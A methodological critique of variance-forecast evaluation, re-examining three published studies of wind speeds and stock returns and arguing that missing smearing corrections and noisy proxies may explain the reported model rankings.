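One way to account for correlation between series is to average the loss differences across all series on each date, then apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the T daily averages. The variance of these averages already reflects the correlation, so there is no need to estimate it separately. Appiah and colleagues do this in their study of range-based variance forecasts, reducing 36,015 outcomes for 21 funds and shares to 1,715 daily averages. They also resample blocks of consecutive dates, keeping all 21 instruments together to preserve the correlation between them.

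Averaging by date deals with correlation between series but leaves correlation between days. One question in the study was whether a longer training history helps boosted trees more than it helps linear regression. The trees' QLIKE was 0.0878 worse than the regression's with only the latest 1,008 days of training data, and 0.0128 worse with all the data since 2004. The change, calculated before rounding, is −0.0751, and its significance depends on how many lags the standard error allows for. The p-values below are adjusted for testing ten comparisons at once.

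| Lags | Standard error | Statistic | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0300 | −2.50 | 0.0497 |
| 10 | 0.0395 | −1.90 | 0.2481 |
| 21 | 0.0460 | −1.63 | 0.4475 |
| 43 | 0.0491 | −1.53 | 0.5090 |

Appiah and colleagues chose four lags in advance because each target covers five days. But the daily averages had a correlation of 0.97 at one day apart and 0.56 at five days apart. Monthly re-estimation and overlapping training data may have added to this persistence. Because the correlation fades so slowly, four lags are probably too few, and the larger standard errors are more believable.

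The 253 dates in 2020, out of 1,715, account for 76.5 percent of the total effect. In 2023–2026 the average effect was −0.0167, less than a quarter of the full-period average. Although the full-period average covers 36,015 outcomes, it therefore depends largely on one episode, the pandemic. A standard error cannot show whether the same training history would give better forecasts in the next crisis.

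## Checking three published comparisons

Three recent studies by overlapping groups of researchers rank variance models by log-scale RMSFE and MAFE. Six questions are enough to check most such rankings.

1. Which proxy did the evaluator use? Against a backward-looking average, a low score mainly means that the forecast resembles that average.
2. Which loss? With squared residuals, RMSFE and MAFE both favour forecasts below the true variance. QLIKE and squared error do not.
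3. What would a perfect forecast score? Against squared residuals, its expected RMSFE is 2.56 with normal innovations and 2.75 with t innovations with six degrees of freedom. A model that scores well below this is probably forecasting too low.
4. Do all the forecasts aim at the same level? A GARCH model forecasts the variance itself. A model fitted to log squared residuals forecasts their geometric mean unless the modeller corrects it.
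5. Do all the models forecast the variance of the same residuals?
6. Does the significance test allow for correlation between days and between series, and did the evaluator choose the models before seeing the test scores?

### Wind at 141 Italian stations

Meli Chrisko and Otto estimated their models on 1,827 days of wind speeds and tested them on the 365 days of 2021. They fitted each station separately with GARCH(1,1) and with EGARCH, a version in which rises and falls in the wind can affect the variance differently. They compared these mainly with a spatial GARCH model, in which a station's variance depends on the previous day's squared residuals and variances at other stations. The other stations are those within 55 km, the five nearest, or those upwind.

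The study also uses two mean models. The local model predicts each station's wind from its wind the previous day, and the spatial model also uses the wind at neighbouring stations. The table gives the RMSFE of every combination.

| Variance model | Mean model | 10 m, against ε² | 10 m, against EWMA | 100 m, against ε² | 100 m, against EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH(1,1) | Local | 3.10 | 0.54 | 3.04 | 0.46 |
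| EGARCH | Local | 3.12 | 0.59 | 3.10 | 0.58 |
| Spatial, five nearest | Local | 3.11 | 0.65 | 3.05 | 0.53 |
| Spatial, within 55 km | Local | 3.31 | 1.04 | 3.12 | 0.71 |
| Spatial, upwind | Local | 3.37 | 1.11 | 3.23 | 0.90 |
| Spatial, five nearest | Spatial | 3.24 | 0.96 | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Spatial, within 55 km | Spatial | 3.01 | 0.72 | 3.06 | 0.68 |
| Spatial, upwind | Spatial | 3.31 | 1.03 | 3.29 | 1.03 |

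Most of each score against the squared residual is noise. In squared terms, the scores range from 9.06 to 11.34. If the innovations were normal, a perfect forecast would still score 6.55, which is 72 percent of the best score and 58 percent of the worst.

Fat tails could account for the rest. If the innovations had a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a perfect forecast would have an expected RMSFE of 3.14 and an expected MAFE of 2.33. GARCH(1,1) at 10 metres scored 3.10 and 2.30. But with normal innovations, forecasts of 2.4 times the true variance would give almost the same scores, 3.10 and 2.27. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether GARCH forecast the variance almost perfectly or more than doubled it. The average of ε²/ĥ would distinguish the two cases, because it would be about 1 in the first and 0.41 in the second.

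The scores against the EWMA look much better, but the table omits an obvious competitor, a forecast that repeats yesterday's EWMA. This forecast requires no model and would probably have come first by a wide margin. By the earlier calculation, its RMSFE would be about 0.08, or about 0.15 if the true variance were twice yesterday's EWMA, while the best score in the table is 0.46.

Meli Chrisko and Otto attribute GARCH's good scores against the EWMA target to the target's smoothing. Their equations suggest the more specific reason that GARCH and the EWMA both use a station's own squared residuals, whereas the spatial model, as written in the paper, gives a station's own latest residual no direct weight.

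The two models that trade first place at 10 metres when the proxy changes, the 55 km spatial model and plain GARCH, forecast the variance of different residuals. Among the models that use the local mean, GARCH has the lowest RMSFE and the lowest MAFE at both heights and against both proxies, so the lead never changes hands. (The spatial variance model adds a small mean correction of its own, but its two coefficients nearly cancel, at −0.61 and 0.66 for the five nearest stations at 10 metres.)

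GARCH has only a small lead over the five-nearest model against squared residuals. At 10 metres, their errors are 3.101 and 3.111, a difference of 0.06 when squared. The paper has no significance test for this difference. If the two forecasts typically differ by 0.3 in logs and the study's errors are equivalent to about 1,200 independent ones, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3 between stations, the standard error of the squared difference is about 2 × 0.3 × 2.22/√1,200 = 0.04. GARCH's lead would then be 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

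The spatial mean model also makes the scores harder to compare, because its residuals may differ in shape from GARCH's, and the log scale removes only differences in size. The spatial model scores 3.01 and GARCH 3.10, a gap of 0.09. The scores for perfect forecasts under normal and t innovations differ by twice that much.

The three definitions of neighbours also seem to produce three different sets of spatial-mean residuals, judging by the AIC, a likelihood-based measure of fit to the training data. At 10 metres, the three spatial variance models have AICs between 201,025 and 212,879 with the local mean, but between −161,542 and 91,950 with the spatial mean. If the likelihoods are normal, the spatial-mean range, divided over 257,607 training observations, implies that the typical residual variance is about 2.7 times as large with upwind neighbours as with the five nearest. The paper concludes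 that the 55 km version forecasts best once the mean model accounts for spatial dependence, but the competing versions had different targets.

Finally, the spatial mean model uses the wind at neighbouring stations on the same day, which nobody knows when making the forecast. Its residual is what remains after seeing the neighbours' wind, and this can be far smaller than the error of a real forecast. Take two stations, each of which depends on the other's wind that day with a coefficient of 0.8. If their shocks are independent with variance 1, the error in forecasting either station a day ahead has variance

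(1 + 0.8²)/(1 − 0.8²)² = 12.7.

The coefficient is realistic, since the paper's joint model of the two heights estimates 0.80 at 10 metres with nearest neighbours. A wind-power producer who used the variance of these residuals to measure the uncertainty about tomorrow's wind would leave much too small a margin.

Several of the study's conclusions do not depend on these scores. Wind variance changes over time. In the spatial model with 55 km neighbours and the local mean, the carry-over coefficient β rises from 0.50 at 10 metres to 0.79 at 100 metres. The spatial mean model also removes much of the dependence between stations. With the five nearest neighbours at 100 metres, the share of days on which a test finds no spatial correlation in the residuals rises from zero to 77 percent. With the local mean, upwind neighbours give the worst forecasts against both proxies.

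To test whether neighbouring stations improve the variance forecasts, the researchers could fit every variance model to the residuals of the same mean model, one that uses only the previous day's wind. They could then score the forecasts by QLIKE against squared residuals and run the Diebold-Mariano test on the daily averages across stations.

### A log-ARCH model scored against two proxies

The wind study also includes a multivariate log-ARCH model that covers both heights at once. Its error against squared residuals is between 2.30 and 2.52, which is much lower than that of any model in the table above and lower than the 2.56 that a perfect forecast would get with normal innovations. Its error against the EWMA is between 1.02 and 2.23, mostly much higher than those of the other models.

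A forecast that is much too low would produce this pattern. Take the version with 55 km neighbours at 100 metres. Against the EWMA its RMSFE is 2.17 and its MAFE is 2.01. The two are so close that the error must be of similar size on most days, about 2 in logs, or a factor of 7.5. If the forecasts were 7.5 times too high, their expected RMSFE against squared residuals would be about

√(4.93 + (2.01 + 1.27)²) = 3.96.

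If they were 7.5 times too low, it would be about

√(4.93 + (−2.01 + 1.27)²) = 2.34.

The reported score is 2.41. The forecasts therefore appear to be several times too low, which lowers their RMSFE against squared residuals.

The paper's description of the method fits this reading. Meli Chrisko and Otto estimate the model on log squared residuals and exponentiate the fitted values to get variances, but mention no correction for the mean of log z². The version with upwind neighbours scores best on the smoothed proxies, and they conclude from this that directional information becomes more useful when the proxy is less noisy. But that version may score best only because its forecasts are less far below the variance than those of the other two. Multiplying each version's forecasts by its own smearing factor, estimated on the training data, would show how much of the difference in scores comes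 from the forecasts' overall level.

### Twenty-nine Dow Jones stocks

Mattera and Otto forecast the variance of 29 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, mainly with log-ARCH models. They re-estimated each model daily on the latest 2,540 days and tested it on the last 500 days of the sample, which ends in October 2022. Their benchmark is a log-ARCH model for each stock on its own. Their network model adds same-day spillovers between similar stocks, using a method that Otto, Dogan and Taspinar developed for spatial data in *Dynamic Spatiotemporal ARCH Models*. They tried twelve networks, which combine three measures of similarity with four ways of turning similarity into links.

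| Forecast | Average RMSFE | Average MAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ARCH benchmark | 2.82 | 2.00 |
| Twelve network versions | 2.45–2.55 | 1.86–1.94 |
| Benchmark without its smearing correction (calculated) | 2.52 | 1.91 |

All twelve networks beat the benchmark on both scores, and the paper concludes that network information makes the forecasts more accurate. The calculation in the last row of the table suggests a different explanation.

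Both models start from a regression of the log squared return on the previous day's, whose constant, φ₀, absorbs the mean of log z². The benchmark takes that mean out again with the smearing estimate:

log ĥₜ₊₁ = φ̂₀ + φ̂₁·log yₜ² + log(average of exp(û)),

where y is the return and û are the regression's residuals. The paper's formula for the network forecast is

log ĥₜ₊₁ = (I − ρ̂W)⁻¹·(Γ̂·log yₜ² + φ̂₀).

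Here log ĥ and log y² are lists with one entry per stock, W contains the network links, ρ is the strength of the spillovers, and Γ contains each stock's response to its own last squared return. The formula has no smearing term. The paper says it estimates the constant with the smearing method, but its equation for this is a plain average of residuals, without the exponential and logarithm that make up the correction. It also states that φ₀ includes the mean of log z². Taken literally, the network formula forecasts the average log squared return, which is the forecast with the lowest expected RMSFE.

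The 2024 journal version by Mattera and Otto has the same two formulas and correctly notes that the network model is identical to the benchmark without spillovers (ρ = 0). The printed forecast formulas still differ in that case, because only one contains the smearing term.

The size of the gap also fits. With normal innovations, the correction adds 1.27² = 1.61 to the expected squared score. The benchmark's squared score is 7.95 and the networks' scores range from 5.98 to 6.49, so the gaps are 1.46 to 1.97. Subtracting 1.61 from the benchmark's score leaves 6.34, or an RMSFE of 2.52, which is within the networks' range. If the innovations have a t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the correction adds 2.25, and the uncorrected benchmark would have an RMSFE of 2.39, better than every network. Under normality, the correction also adds about 0.09 to MAFE, compared with gaps of 0.06 to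 0.15 in the table.

All twelve networks also score below 2.56. For one stock, that would take only a little luck, because the standard error of a perfect forecast's RMSFE over 500 days is about 0.14. It is less likely for an average over 29 stocks, particularly since stock returns usually have fat tails, which raise the perfect-forecast score.

The significance tests do not rule out this explanation. For each stock, the journal version compares the benchmark with the best network using two tests, Diebold-Mariano and Clark-West. The Clark-West test is for comparing a model with a larger one that contains it. The larger model loses accuracy by estimating coefficients that may really be zero, so the test adds back the average squared difference between the two forecasts.

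Suppose the network contributes nothing and the two forecasts differ only by a constant 1.27. Let their shared errors have a variance of 6.34, the figure left after taking the correction out of the benchmark's score. The daily loss difference then averages 1.61 and has a standard deviation of 2 × 1.27 × √6.34 = 6.40. Over 500 days the expected Diebold-Mariano statistic is

√500 × 1.61/6.40 = 5.6.

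The Clark-West test adds another 1.61 to the average, which doubles the expected statistic to 11.3. In the journal version, the medians over the 29 stocks are 5.3 for the first test and 11.5 for Clark-West. So both tests would be about as significant as in the paper even if the networks were useless.

This is a possible explanation, not an established error, because the program that produced the forecasts may include a correction that the printed formula leaves out. The Diebold-Mariano statistics also range from 1.0 for Verizon to 10.2 for Amgen, a wider spread than sampling error around a common value of 5.6 would normally produce, although the size of the smearing term differs between stocks too. Networks could also plausibly help, because the benchmark relies on a single squared return, which is a very noisy signal, and averaging the signals of similar stocks should reduce the noise.

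The test statistics on absolute errors for single stocks run from 23 to 52, which is hard to reconcile with average MAFE gaps of at most 0.15 over 500 days. For Verizon, the statistic is 23 in favour of the best network. Yet in Mattera and Otto's preprint, the benchmark has a lower MAFE on Verizon (2.31) than both the network with the best average RMSFE (2.34) and the network with the best average MAFE (2.37). The journal version's tests on averages across stocks look more believable, with p-values between 0.0001 and 0.087.

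Comparisons among the twelve networks are more reliable, because the same formula produced all their forecasts and any missing correction affects them all. The model confidence set kept three networks, all based on nearest neighbours rather than correlations between returns. This is reasonable evidence about which network best predicts log squared returns, although the average squared losses of the three differ by only 1 percent.

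The paper's practical advice is to combine the forecasts of several networks, but the combined forecasts have the same problem. Its best combination, with an average RMSFE of 2.36, uses weights from a regression of the actual values on the forecasts. If those values are log squared returns, the weights will bring the combined forecast close to the average log squared return. The combination would then score well even if it understated the variance.

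Multiplying each network forecast by a smearing factor from its own training window would test the explanation directly. The factor should come from the forecast's own log errors, not from û, because same-day spillovers spread each stock's surprise to the others. If the networks' RMSFE then rose to about 2.8, the correction would explain most of their lead. If they still led clearly, the network information would explain the lead. According to the paper, its code and data are public, so the test would need no new data.

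### Sixteen S&P 500 stocks

Meli Chrisko and colleagues tested a similar log-ARCH model against GARCH models on 16 large American stocks. They estimated each model once, on 6,244 days starting in December 1998, and forecast the 252 trading days up to 20 October 2024. Every model's target was the squared daily return. They tried ten versions of the network in the models that use one.

DCC and BEKK are established GARCH models that forecast covariances between stocks as well as variances. GARCH-X adds the past squared returns and variances of linked stocks to each stock's GARCH equation. The ranges cover the ten networks.

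| Model | RMSFE | MAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic log-ARCH | 2.543–2.975 | 1.902–2.280 |
| Circular spatiotemporal GARCH | 2.803–3.179 | 2.011–2.360 |
| Spatial GARCH-X | 2.883–2.886 | 2.083–2.086 |
| DCC | 2.908 | 2.100 |
| BEKK, asymmetric | 2.908 | 2.099 |
| BEKK, symmetric | 2.923 | 2.112 |
| Spatiotemporal EGARCH | 3.292–4.835 | 2.467–3.500 |
| Proximity-structured BEKK | 5.714–5.722 | 5.182–5.190 |

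The paper reports that the log-ARCH model is the most accurate. The model's forecast formula has the same form as Mattera and Otto's network formula, with an estimated constant and no smearing term. So the log-ARCH model seems to forecast the geometric mean of the squared return, while the GARCH models it was compared with seem to forecast the variance.

The winner's lead is again about the size that the missing correction alone would produce. Its best version has a squared score of 6.47, against 8.46 for DCC, a gap of 1.99. The missing correction would produce a gap of 1.61 with normal innovations and 2.25 with t innovations with six degrees of freedom. In MAFE the gap is 0.20, and the missing correction would produce 0.09 with normal innovations and 0.21 with t innovations.

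If the log-ARCH forecasts have no average error on the log scale, correcting them would raise their best RMSFE to 2.84 with normal innovations and 2.95 with t innovations. A score of 2.84 would rank the model second, behind the best spatiotemporal GARCH, while 2.95 would also put it behind DCC and both established BEKK models. We cannot tell from the paper's scores which outcome is correct, because they do not include the average log error or the average of y²/ĥ.

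The significance tests handle the correlation between stocks properly, by using daily averages over all 16 stocks. The log-ARCH model beats every rival with a p-value below 0.001. But a constant shift of 1.27 would produce the same result. Even if the noise in all 16 stocks moved in perfect step, so that they carried no more information than one, the expected statistic over 252 days would be

√252 × 1.61/(2 × 1.27 × 2.22) = 4.5.

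The tests also use each model's best network, which the researchers chose using the same test year. The log-ARCH model gains most from this, because its scores vary far more between networks than those of GARCH-X. With one of the ten networks, it scored 2.975, which is worse than DCC's single attempt even before any correction.

Small differences in forecast level could also matter among the GARCH models. GARCH-X beats DCC by 0.146 in average squared loss, with a p-value of 0.007. With normal innovations, GARCH-X would have this advantage if its forecasts were 6 percent lower than DCC's and otherwise equally good.

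The model in last place shows how much level can affect this kind of ranking. The proximity-structured BEKK model restricts BEKK by linking each stock mainly to similar ones. Its RMSFE of 5.715 and MAFE of 5.182 are so close that nearly all its log errors must have the same sign. If they all do, the average error is 5.18 and the standard deviation around it is

√(5.715² − 5.182²) = 2.41.

Subtracting the 1.27 expected from a perfect forecast leaves 3.91, so the forecast variances were probably about 50 times too high. The training data support this. The model's BIC, another measure of fit based on the likelihood, is worse than DCC's by about 2.6 per stock and day. Overstating the variance fiftyfold would worsen the BIC by about 2.9, compared with about 45 for understating it fiftyfold.

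With its average error removed, this model would score 2.41. DCC would score between about 2.5 and 2.6 if its level is right. The last-placed model may therefore follow changes in the variance about as well as DCC does, and most of its error may come from getting the scale wrong. It is still useless as published, because a bank that relied on it would overstate the standard deviation sevenfold. Meli Chrisko and colleagues conclude that proximity-based formulations "underperform markedly", but a fault in the estimation that inflates the variance would produce the same scores as a poor formulation.

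Some of the findings still hold. The log-ARCH model takes about two and a half minutes to estimate, compared with eight minutes for DCC and 64 hours for the asymmetric BEKK model. The choice of network hardly matters for GARCH-X. Within the log-ARCH model, where every version has the same formula, the fully connected networks score between 2.616 and 2.627. Keeping only links in which one stock's past helps to predict another lowers the score to between 2.543 and 2.591. This is moderate evidence for filtering the links, but it comes from a single test year.

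To decide whether log-ARCH forecasts the variance better than GARCH, the researchers would need to choose each model's network on data from before the test year and multiply the log-ARCH forecasts by a smearing factor from the training period. They could then compare all the models by QLIKE and report the average of y²/ĥ for each. If the log-ARCH model still came first, its lead could not come from forecasting too low.
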